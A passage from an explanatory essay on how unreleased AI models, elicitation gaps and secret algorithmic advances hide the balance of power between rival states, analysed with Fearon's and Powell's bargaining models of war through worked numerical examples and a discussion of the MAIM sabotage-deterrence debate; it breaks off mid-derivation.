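# Unreleased AI Capabilities as a Barrier to Step-by-Step Bargaining Between Rival States

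## Why bargaining in small steps depends on knowing the balance of power

Step-by-step renegotiation means repeatedly revising an agreement by small amounts as the balance of power between the parties changes. Political scientists study it with the bargaining model of war, a family of simple mathematical games in which two states want the same thing and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. In the standard version, a state that slowly loses power relative to a rival does better to concede a little at a time than to fight. To concede the right amount, it has to know how much power it has lost.

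Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the balance of power between states harder to know. A lead in AI can help a state with cyber operations, weapons research and economic growth, and so strengthen its position against a rival. Private companies hold much of this capability. They may use a model for months before releasing it, and they keep their best methods secret. When the United States and China bargain over AI, neither sees the whole balance. One view is that this would wreck a deal even if AI improved at a perfectly steady pace. Another is that rivals can read the balance well enough to bargain, and a third is that disclosure would do too much harm or solve too little. All three views start from the same theory of why states fight.

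### Dividing something worth 1

War is destructive whoever wins, so two governments that both expect it to harm them have a reason to agree instead on a settlement that reflects its likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon's (1995) central puzzle was why governments sometimes fight anyway. He argued that many familiar explanations don't solve it. Each government may have expected to gain more than it would lose, or no world authority may have stood in the way, but neither fact explains why they didn't find a settlement that avoided the destruction.

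Fearon illustrates the point with two players who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can go to war instead. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives both more than that, such as $31 and $69, leaves both better off than fighting.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, an article of 2006, sets up the same problem in a notation that makes it easier to follow a changing balance. The thing in dispute, say a territory, is worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p and takes everything, and State B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a share d of the value, so the winner gets only 1 − d. The expected payoffs from fighting are therefore:

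- for A, p(1 − d)
- for B, (1 − p)(1 − d)

In Powell's game, B makes an offer, and A can accept it or fight. If B knows A's chance of winning, p, and the share of the stakes that war would destroy, d, it can work out the least that A will accept, x* = p(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.1, x* is 0.45, so B can offer A 0.45 and keep 0.55. B could have expected only 0.45 from fighting, so it gains the full 0.1 that war would have destroyed.

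However strong A is, B prefers conceding to fighting as long as war would leave the two states with less in total. If p were 0.9, B would have to hand over 0.81 and keep only 0.19, but war would leave it with 0.09.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both states prefer to war. In the example, it runs from 0.45, the least A will accept, to 0.55, the most B will give up. When A grows stronger, p rises and the range shifts upward, but its width stays d. So a strong A poses no special danger in this model, provided that the division shifts with the range.

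Fearon states three assumptions behind the result: there is a true probability that A would win, the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize finely. The third looks doubtful for something like a throne, but Fearon answers that side payments and linked deals can usually make up the difference. Powell adds that even if the prize could not be divided, the two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would do better than by fighting because a lottery destroys nothing. However, the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand over the prize.

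### Why states fight anyway

Fearon finds two mechanisms that can keep rational governments from reaching a settlement inside the bargaining range. One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. If two players dividing $100 each felt sure of winning a war that would cost them $20 apiece, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could give both that much.

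This mechanism requires both ignorance of a rival's strength and a reason to misrepresent one's own, because otherwise governments could simply tell each other how strong they are. If A is stronger than B believes, A could say so, B could raise its offer, and both would avoid a war. But A would like a better deal whether or not it is strong, so it has a reason to exaggerate. It may also have a reason to hide its strength, if showing it would help B prepare. Fearon analyses a game in which a state can announce, at no cost, what it would fight for. The rival learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war does not change. Costly acts, such as mobilising troops, reveal more, though some of them also make war more likely.

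The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia is Fearon's main example of a hidden balance. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 percent, so at least one side was wrong. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew far more than any outsider about how a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Historians mostly agree that the Japanese government would have compromised, but it had no good way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's statements about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

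The other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger. This can happen even when both governments agree on the current balance of power. Suppose A is growing stronger. Both states might prefer a fixed division to a war today, but no court can hold A to that division later, when it will be able to demand more. B may then launch a preventive attack to stop A from becoming stronger. In Fearon's account, B may do this even if it never expects A to attack, because it wants to avoid the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime.

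### A balance that moves a little each month

Now suppose that AI progress makes A steadily stronger, raising p by 0.02 each month. Suppose also, for now, that the two states divide benefits worth 1 each month without looking further ahead. With d still at 0.1, B's offer has to rise by 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, each month.

| Month | p | B's offer to A | What B keeps | What B could expect from fighting |
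|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.468 | 0.532 | 0.432 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.342 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.666 | 0.334 | 0.234 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.018 |

B loses nearly everything in two years, yet neither side goes to war. In every row, B keeps 0.1 more by conceding than it could expect from a war, and A gets exactly what a war would have brought it.

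Governments do look ahead, of course, and Powell's main result concerns what happens when they do. Suppose that A's chance of winning will jump by an amount Δ next month and then stay there. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a month from then on. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole prize this month and 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) in every later month. For a B that cares about the future almost as much as the present, one good month hardly counts. Comparing the two lasting payoffs shows that B fights whenever

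Δ(1 − d) > d.

If d is 0.1, the threshold is a jump of about 0.11. With a jump from 0.5 to 0.8, war now is worth 0.45 a month to B, while waiting leaves it with 0.28. Both states would do better with a permanent even split than with war, since each would get 0.5 instead of 0.45. But after the jump, A could get 0.72 by fighting and would no longer settle for 0.5. B can foresee this, so it attacks first, even though neither state has hidden information.

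Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting, so large, rapid shifts cause war. A shift of 0.02 a month is far below that threshold, because it moves A's war payoff by 0.018 and the surplus is 0.1.

Some concessions change the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Advanced computer chips would do the same in a deal about AI, since the side that receives them can train stronger models. Powell reports an earlier proof by Fearon that if every concession is small and changes p only slightly, the states go on adjusting and never fight. War becomes a danger when a concession makes p jump, as control of a mountain pass might. If war destroys a share d of the benefits and the conceding side makes the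 offers, as B does here, Powell finds that the jump must reach d/(1 − d), which is again 0.11, to make fighting certain. If the side that wants more makes the demands, a much smaller jump can be enough.

Slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes after a delay, as Krainin (2015) proved in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*. In the monthly example, six shifts of 0.02 add up to 0.12, which is past the threshold, so a patient B that compared today with half a year from now could prefer to fight at the start. The peaceful outcome in the table therefore assumes that governments look little further than the current month, or that the shift levels off before it totals about 0.11. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, likewise find that a long, slow shift can lead to war when arming is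 costly, though in their model states can sometimes avoid the war through a single large bargain, backed by the declining state's threat to fight. They also point out that power has often shifted fast without a war, so the historical record supports Powell's rule only loosely.

These are all commitment problems, which would arise even between governments that knew everything about each other. The effect of hidden AI capability is easiest to see in the gentler case, where the monthly adjustment would have worked.

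### What p measures, and what counts as failure

The model is about war, but Powell applies the same condition to coups, civil wars and politicians who lock in a policy so that their successors cannot change it. In each case the parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot make binding commitments about the future. They can use some form of power to secure a share, but doing so destroys part of the total.

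Read this way, p stands for bargaining strength in general, and p(1 − d) for whatever A could secure by acting alone. Between two states with advanced AI, acting alone could mean launching a cyberattack on the other's data centres, cutting off its chip supplies, or leaving an agreement and racing ahead. The share d covers the damage, lost trade and added risk. A bargaining failure is then any costly breakdown that both sides would have preferred to avoid. This includes a treaty that collapses without any fighting because one party thinks its share no longer matches its strength.

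### The assumption that both sides know p

Every offer in the table depends on p, so B must know p each month to calculate the right offer. In month 6, for example, B needs to know that p has reached 0.62 to offer 0.558. If B still offered 0.45, the offer would be refused. To work out p, B needs to know p's starting value as well as its rise of 0.02 a month.

Powell deliberately assumed away uncertainty to isolate commitment problems, and he acknowledges that most real conflicts probably involve some private information as well. The assumption is often tolerable for armies and territory, since governments can count ships and divisions. The Russians could do so in 1904, but they misjudged how well Japanese troops would fight after ten years of reform. AI capability is more like the quality of troops than the number of ships. Three things in particular can hide it.

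An unreleased model is an AI model that its developer has and may be using, but that outsiders cannot use or test. If a company finishes training a model in March, uses it in its own research, and releases it in September, a rival that studies the company's public products will spend those six months studying the previous model.

Even a model that outsiders can test may be more capable than their tests show. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, better tools, more computing power or further training. Suppose a tester gives a model one attempt to break into a practice computer network, and it fails. Another team lets the same model run its own code and try a hundred times, and it gets in. A rival that had read only the first result would underestimate p.

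The last of the three is a secret algorithmic advance, a better method that yields more capability from the same compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models). If a laboratory finds a way to train equally good models with half the chips and tells no one, a rival that estimates the laboratory's strength by counting chips will underestimate it by a factor of two, even if the count is accurate.

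Together these make up A's unobserved lead, the part of its AI capability that B cannot see. Withheld models and undisclosed methods fit Fearon's idea of private information better than an elicitation gap does, because the developer knows about them but may not know about the gap. Even then, the developer's government, which does the negotiating, may not know what the developer knows. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. So if nobody has noticed what a model can do, A and B share the same mistaken value of p and can still strike a deal based on it. The gap becomes private information once A's engineers close it without B finding out.

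## The view that hidden capability makes step-by-step bargaining fail

Small, regular concessions keep the peace only if B knows how large to make them. On the most pessimistic view, B will not know this if A builds its models in private. Even if A grows stronger at a steady rate and B is willing to concede, B has to guess what A would now accept, and it may guess too low.

The monthly example can show how much uncertainty it takes to break a deal. Suppose B last saw the balance clearly when p was 0.5. A has not released its best models since then, and B thinks A may be 0 to 10 months further on, with every lead in that range equally likely. A gains 0.02 a month, so B puts p between 0.5 and 0.7. War would still destroy a tenth of the value, so the least A will accept, p(1 − d), lies between 0.45 and 0.63. The width of uncertainty, W, is the difference between the most and the least that one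 side thinks its rival might expect to gain by fighting. Here W is 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18. A knows its own strength, and it fights if B offers less than its minimum.

### The best offer to a rival of unknown strength

B could offer 0.63, which even the strongest possible A would accept. That would leave B with 0.37 for certain, but if A had made no progress, B would have given away 0.18 more than it needed to. B could also offer 0.45, assuming A is no stronger than before, but then any A that had advanced would refuse. The best offer is somewhere in between.

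To find it, suppose that B is thinking of offering x and considers adding a small amount, e. The addition costs B e whenever A would have accepted x anyway, and the chance of that is (x − 0.45)/W. There is also a chance of e/W that the addition wins over an A that would otherwise have fought. B then saves d, everything the war would have destroyed, because an A that only just accepts is no better off than if it had fought. So B should go on adding as long as

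d × e/W > e × (x − 0.45)/W,

which simplifies to x < 0.45 + d. B's best offer is therefore the weakest rival's minimum plus d, or 0.55. If that sum ever came to more than the strongest rival's minimum, B would stop at the strongest rival's minimum, since no A would hold out for more.

An A whose minimum lies above 0.55 refuses. Those cases take up 0.08 of a range that is 0.18 wide, so the risk of failure is 44 percent. In general, the risk is:

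- zero if W ≤ d
- 1 − d/W if W > d

Offering 0.55 is B's best choice on average. It gives B an expected payoff of about 0.39, against 0.37 from the safe offer and 0.36 from the lowest one. B accepts a 44 percent risk of war for an average gain of less than 0.02 because most of the harm falls on A, whose average payoff drops from 0.63 to 0.57. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, studied a similar game with a single offer. He concluded that this kind of uncertainty is greatest, and armed conflict most likely, as two states approach equal power, which is about where B could no longer observe the balance of power.

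The risk depends heavily on how much progress A might be hiding:

| Longest lead A might be hiding | W | B's best offer | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.036 | 0.486 | 0% |
| 5 months | 0.090 | 0.540 | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.108 | 0.550 | 7% |
| 10 months | 0.180 | 0.550 | 44% |
| 20 months | 0.360 | 0.550 | 72% |

A's true progress is the same in every row, and B could match it if B saw each monthly step. The risk depends on the unobserved lead, which becomes dangerous at a little over five and a half months. If A gained only 0.01 a month but might be hiding 20 months of gains, W would again be 0.18 and the risk again 44 percent. If A gained 0.04 a month but could never hide more than two months of gains, the risk would be zero.

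This condition has the same form as Powell's threshold for preventive war, which is a coming jump in p of about 0.11. The deal can fail if p may already have risen by more than 0.11 without B noticing. So even smooth progress can make the deal fail if the possible unnoticed rise is about as large as a sudden jump that would do the same.

The numbers illustrate a single round with even odds and are not a forecast. Other beliefs give other results. If B were 95 percent sure that A had made no progress, and gave the remaining 5 percent to a lead of four months, W would be only 0.072. B would still do best to offer 0.45 and accept a 5 percent risk of refusal, because a larger offer to guard against such an unlikely case would give up too much. A refusal also need not mean war at once. B might make a better offer and learn from A's answers. The more hopeful view rests partly on this process, called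 screening.

### Why A cannot simply say how strong it is

A cannot solve this problem by telling B the truth. If B took A's word, an A that had made no progress would claim a ten-month lead and collect 0.63 instead of 0.55. Every A would make the same claim, so B would learn nothing from it, as with the announcements in Fearon's game that have no direct effect on payoffs.

A may also want to play down what its laboratories can do, for fear of how B would respond to a large lead. B might attack A's data centres before the lead grows, put more effort into stealing A's models, or cut off more of A's chips. B therefore cannot trust a claim of modest capability either.

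A state can have both incentives in the same crisis. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses China's entry into the Korean War as an example. In the autumn of 1950 the American government was deciding whether to advance into North Korea. China wanted to prevent this, and showing its army might have done so. Instead, China secretly moved more than 300,000 troops across the border, with orders to hide by day and freeze if an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command still estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 troops, and it began an offensive it expected to finish by Christmas. A Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive. Slantchev argues that showing the army would have been very risky for China, because the Americans had far superior air power and could have attacked the troops before they fought. Secrecy made deterrence less likely to work but improved China's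 chances in the fighting if deterrence failed.

Slantchev models this dilemma as a game in which a state that may be weak or strong makes a demand. Its rival can accept or go to war, and before fighting it can buy extra forces, which are worth their cost only against a strong opponent. A strong state can get better terms by demanding a lot, but a large demand reveals its strength, and the rival then arms before fighting. So the strong state sometimes makes the same small demand that a weak one would.

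How often a strong state feigns weakness depends on when the rival would start to arm. Suppose the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and would arm if it thought the chance of facing a strong state was more than one in four. Out of every twelve such crises, six involve a weak state, and all six weak states make the small demand. Two of the six strong states can also make it without causing the rival to arm, because only a quarter of the states making the small demand are then strong. A state that makes no show of strength may therefore still be strong. Slantchev also finds that strong states feign weakness more often when preparing costs the rival more.

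This fits some AI capabilities well. Suppose A has an unreleased model that has found serious flaws in B's military networks. A could prove its strength by showing B the flaws, but B would then repair them, and A would lose part of that strength. Lindsey (2015) makes the point more broadly in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*. He notes that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to reveal their capabilities, but argues that both strong and weak states may still choose to conceal them.

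States may even create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information, each choose how much to invest in their military, and then bargain. In a large class of such games, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

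If B cannot observe A's spending but feels sure that A has armed heavily, B makes a generous offer and A accepts it. But A could have saved the money and received the same offer, so B should not have been so sure. If B instead feels sure that A has not armed, it offers little, and A gains by arming in secret. No predictable choice is stable, so A does best to be unpredictable. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. If they are right, more openness at the start of a negotiation would not be enough, because both sides would have reasons to become secretive again.

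Repeated bargaining adds another difficulty because accepting an offer reveals information about A's lead. Suppose B knows that A has either no lead or a ten-month lead. B offers 0.50, and A accepts. An A with a ten-month lead would have refused, so B learns that A has no lead and can cut its offer to 0.468 next month. A can foresee this and may reject an offer that it would have accepted if there were no next month. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, calls this a ratchet effect. In his model, a government makes offers to a rebel group but cannot promise to keep its terms once the rebels have shown weakness by accepting. This makes it harder for the government to tell weak rebels from strong ones. Agreements that states revise every month are especially exposed to this problem because there is always a next offer.

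A generous offer, by contrast, may concede too much. Suppose B plays safe by conceding 0.63, then finds out that A had made no progress. B is left with 0.37, though it could expect 0.45 from fighting an A of that strength. As Fearon (2021) points out, a state that regrets a deal can always go back to war. Both sides therefore have to keep preferring the settlement to war, whatever they later learn about each other.

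### Whether a better procedure would help

Part of the 44 percent risk comes from the rules of the example, in which B makes one offer and A accepts it or fights. A mediator or longer talks might lower the risk. To find out how much, Fey and Ramsay looked in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* for results that hold under any bargaining procedure between two states, as long as each remains free to reject a settlement and fight.

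The argument relies on a theorem called the revelation principle. Any outcome that a bargaining procedure can achieve can also be achieved by a simpler scheme, in which each state reports its private information to a neutral party, which then applies a fixed rule that gives no state a reason to lie. If no such scheme can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can, however elaborate.

Fey and Ramsay's main finding is that whether bargaining can avoid war depends on what the states are uncertain about. Suppose first that everyone knows A would win with probability 0.5, but neither side knows how much a war would hurt the other. An arbitrator could propose an even split. Each state would expect less than half from a war, whatever its own costs, so both would accept. This kind of uncertainty can still lead to war under some procedures, but at least one procedure avoids it. Fey and Ramsay give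 the example of Britain in the 1930s, which knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with, because A's hidden strength also changes what B would get from a war. Fey and Ramsay's example is the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when Egypt and Syria did not doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. They prove that if the total cost of war is below a certain threshold, every bargaining procedure leaves some chance of war. The threshold is the most by which the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning can exceed 1 when added together. Suppose the strongest version of each state would put its own chance at 0.6. The estimates add up to 1.2, so the threshold is 0.2. If war would cost the two states less than that in total, no procedure can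 guarantee peace without something like a subsidy from a third country.

The same reasoning gives a less gloomy answer for the ten-month example. An arbitrator could propose that A receive 0.63, whatever its strength, and every A would accept. B would also accept, though only just, because it would keep 0.37 and can expect only 0.36 on average from fighting an A of unknown strength. So a peaceful procedure exists, although B would rather make its own lower offer and take the risk. Once A might be hiding more than about 11 months of progress, however, B would do better on average to fight than to concede what the strongest possible A would demand, and a weaker A would never admit that it deserved less. Between roughly six and 11 months, a good mediator could prevent a failure that B's own best offer would risk. Beyond that, no procedure can rule out failure unless it also lets B see more of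 A's strength.

Uncertainty about AI capability is mostly of the harder kind. If A has a secret model that is good at cyberattack, A can expect to do better in a confrontation and B can expect to do worse.

### When a release makes steady progress look like a jump

So far B has known that A might be ahead and allowed for it. B may instead judge A only by the models it can see. Suppose A improves its models every month but releases one only every ten months. Between releases, A accepts the old terms to avoid drawing attention to itself. A's true strength rises by 0.02 a month, from 0.50 to 0.70, but B's estimate stays at 0.50 until the release, when it jumps to 0.70.

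A can now ask for 0.18 more at once, ten times the monthly adjustment that the two governments had expected to make. B still has good reason to concede, since it would keep 0.37 by doing so and could expect only 0.27 from a war. But B also has to work out how quickly A made its gain. If it concludes that A gained all of the 0.2 in the past month, it may expect as much again next month. A monthly gain that large is well past Powell's threshold, so a patient B would attack, even though the true monthly step was one tenth as large.

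Suppose B correctly infers that A's capabilities had been improving steadily in secret. B then knows that A's public models can be ten months out of date. From the next month on, it will again wonder how much it is missing, and it can expect another leap at the next release. Because A releases in large steps, B has no chance to adjust its terms in between. For B's planning, the leap would therefore be real, and B would face one large problem instead of a series of small ones.

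Secrecy can do more harm still if A can choose how fast to grow stronger, as a state does when it decides to build a weapon or fund a laboratory. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, *International Organization*, 2014) studies shifts in power that result from such decisions. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters A from making it, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, A may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to prevent. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, even if A is not arming at all. The paper uses the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

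This result weakens the case for relying on threats when bargaining fails. A threat to attack a rival that arms keeps the peace only if the rival can expect to be safe when it does not arm, and that also requires good information.

### Threatening sabotage without seeing the target

The best-known proposal to keep the peace between AI powers relies on such a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a major power will sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival build a system strong enough to dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks would start with spies or hackers secretly spoiling a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or missile strikes. Since each state knows that its own project is vulnerable, none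 should dare to bid for dominance.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They suggest that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, A in the example would gain 0.2 a month instead of 0.02, so one hidden month would make as much difference as ten do now.

A state needs to know what its rival is doing to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the state to rely on espionage at first, which they consider fairly easy because most AI companies have poor security. It could then use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

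Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could see enough of the other's AI development. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake an observer can make. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

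Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, as many American officials realised when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025. A breakthrough might be over before an intelligence agency could report it. The work is also spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying could add to the tension, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

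Arnold worries most that once the two sides understood all this, each might reason, "If my rival believes I am close to superintelligence, it will attack, so I had better attack first." The threat of sabotage would then cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, also accepts that states will respond if a rival pulls ahead. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal lacks a red line that a rival could monitor. AI research will be automated gradually, with each new model speeding up researchers a little more, so a state can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Training a model to program better, for instance, also makes it better at AI research, so an outsider could not easily tell a dangerous project from an ordinary product. Developers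 can also keep improving a model after training, so even a competent inspection might soon be out of date.

Smooth progress helps a state that wants to bargain, since each small step calls for only a small concession. This objection holds that the same small steps make it harder for a state to deter its rival, because it cannot easily threaten war over a change of 0.02. Yet if B lets every small step pass, it may face the whole shift it meant to prevent.

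MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. B is supposed to obtain them by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it cannot tell which projects are dangerous until it has inspectors. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, which would look more like blackmail. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to see, but a line there would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

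Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the proposal, answered these and other critics in a September 2025 essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, so it does not count against MAIM in particular. They say states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings, a known ladder of escalation and some inspections would at least make their reactions more predictable. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

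Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. If two governments misunderstood each other over AI, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

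They are right that the danger does not begin with MAIM, but this supports the pessimistic view of bargaining. Their comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing. If someone took down the American power grid, everyone would know, and only the response would be in doubt. With a secret AI project, B may not know whether anything has happened. A vague threat can deter a visible act, but it is much harder to see how it would deter one that A expects to hide. Early sabotage would also be a poor signal if it hit a project that A knew to be harmless, because A would learn only that restraint had not protected it.

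Whether fear of sabotage would push states towards openness or deeper secrecy remains disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect openness, because inspections would be safer than a standoff in which neither side knows the other's capabilities. Arnold's point about false information suggests deeper secrecy. Both incentives are real, and a state could easily act on both by agreeing to inspections of some sites while hiding its most advanced work at others.

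### Whether to get through the uncertain period quickly

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on whether it is best to shorten the period in which states don't know how strong a rival is. A shorter period might seem better if this ignorance is what makes bargaining fail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, a system that can do most kinds of valuable mental work at least as well as people.

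Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger lies mainly in the time before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Uncertainty about AI could be worse, because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is in private code and data. Kreps concludes that fast development could be safer than slow. She also hopes that AGI itself would help by letting governments simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their actions.

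Her argument depends on governments and leading companies being able to follow each other's progress at least roughly, through signs such as published test results and the scale of training. She admits that this may be hard to arrange, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regards the speed as a danger in itself. Companies and governments cut corners on safety and security when they race, and he finds that AI companies already do. External testing that might once have taken months now often takes days or weeks. He also warns that a state might believe a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent and feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. During the Cold War, the two sides had many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and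 to set up channels for talking to each other. Brundage thinks the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

They also expect very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, with partial versions arriving sooner, so her ambiguous period could last a generation. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period will be short whatever anyone decides, and shortening it further would gain little.

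The bargaining example tends to support Brundage on speed and Kreps on transparency. W depends on how fast A advances and how many months of progress it can hide. If A's pace doubles to 0.04 a month and it can still hide ten months, W rises from 0.18 to 0.36 and the risk of failure from 44 to 72 percent. To bring the risk back to zero at that pace, B would have to see everything more than about 2.8 months old. Faster progress therefore makes each round of bargaining more likely to fail unless the number of months A can hide falls at least in proportion. The collection's editors suspect that much depends on whether competition makes openness harder. A company in a close race and its government both have more to lose by showing rivals what the company has.

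## The view that rivals can read the balance well enough

The 44 percent risk of failure in the ten-month example came from assuming that B made a single offer and knew nothing about A's progress since its last clear look at the balance. Real governments can learn from how a rival answers their offers and from public test results. A hidden lead in AI may also matter less between nuclear powers than the example assumed. If all this is right, A's secrets don't leave B uncertain enough to prevent a deal.

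### Learning from refusals

To see how this learning, or screening, works, suppose B's first offer is no longer final. If A accepts it, the same terms hold for two months. If A refuses, the two states spend the first month without a deal, each getting only what it can secure by acting alone, and then B makes a second and last offer. A's strength stays the same over both months.

As before, the least A will accept is between 0.45 and 0.63, and B opens with 0.55. A may refuse this even if it is more than A's minimum, in the hope of a better offer next month. Accepting gives A 0.55 in each of the two months, or 1.10 in all. If A expects a second offer of 0.60, refusing gives it its minimum this month and 0.60 the next. That totals 1.12 for an A with a minimum of 0.52, which holds out, and 1.08 for an A with a minimum of 0.48, which accepts. The dividing line is a minimum of 0.50. Weaker versions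 of A settle early because they get less from a month without a deal.

B can work this out too. After a refusal, B knows that A's minimum is at least 0.50, so W has fallen from 0.18 to 0.13. B's best offer is still the weakest remaining minimum plus d, which is now 0.60, as A expected.

| A's minimum | Chance | First offer (0.55) | Second offer (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 5 in 18 | accepts | deal already in force |
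| 0.50 to 0.60 | 10 in 18 | refuses | accepts |
| 0.60 to 0.63 | 3 in 18 | refuses | refuses |

The chance that the two states never reach a deal drops from 44 percent to 17 percent. However, A now turns down the first offer 13 times out of 18, so in most cases B must go through a month of conflict to get this information. Further rounds would narrow the range again, though A also has more reason to hold out if it expects them.

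Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studies a declining state's side of this problem, taking Britain in the 1930s as his model. The declining state does not know what the rising state wants. It would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight soon, before it grows weaker. The earlier it stands firm, the stronger it will be in a war, but the more likely it is to fight a war it could have avoided. Powell finds that the declining state generally responds with a series of concessions.

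The monthly example shows why waiting can make sense. If A gains 0.02 a month, three months of concessions lower what B could get from a war by 0.054, from 0.45 to about 0.40, but that loss matters only if war comes anyway. Suppose that an A with limited aims would settle permanently for 0.45, leaving B with 0.55, which is 0.1 more than B could get by fighting now. If three months are enough to find out what A wants, a patient B should wait as long as it puts the chance of limited aims above about 35 percent. If A gained 0.04 a month, the threshold would be about 52 percent.

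Powell's declining state is unsure of its rival's aims, while secret AI work mainly hides a rival's strength. In both cases B is trying to find the least that A will accept, so some of Powell's reasoning carries over. But if B misjudges A's strength, it also misjudges its own chances in a war and may not notice that it is waiting too long. Concessions can also fail to prevent war, as Britain's did.

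Powell's 2004 article *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* treats war as a costly process that unfolds over time, in which either side may collapse. The states can keep bargaining as they fight, so a state unsure of the balance can learn both from the fighting and from the offers its rival rejects. A limited exchange of cyberattacks might work this way. A would gain little in the exchange from a secret model it held back, and using the model would give B some idea of what the model can do.

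### When the balance moves while B is learning

In the two-month example, A's strength stayed the same while B learned about it. But AI companies keep training models during negotiations, so A may gain a new capability that B has not seen before each offer is made. Each month, B could then be learning only how strong A was the month before.

Whether this happens depends on how predictable A's progress is. If B knew where A started and that A gained exactly 0.02 a month, B could raise its estimate by the right amount each month without observing A's progress. But if the gain averages 0.02 and could be anything from 0 to 0.04, B becomes less certain each month, which adds 0.04 × 0.9, or 0.036, to W.

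Now suppose that B learns enough each month, from A's answers and from any other source, to cut W in half. W will settle at the level where the monthly halving just offsets the new uncertainty. Before each offer, that level satisfies

W = W/2 + 0.036,

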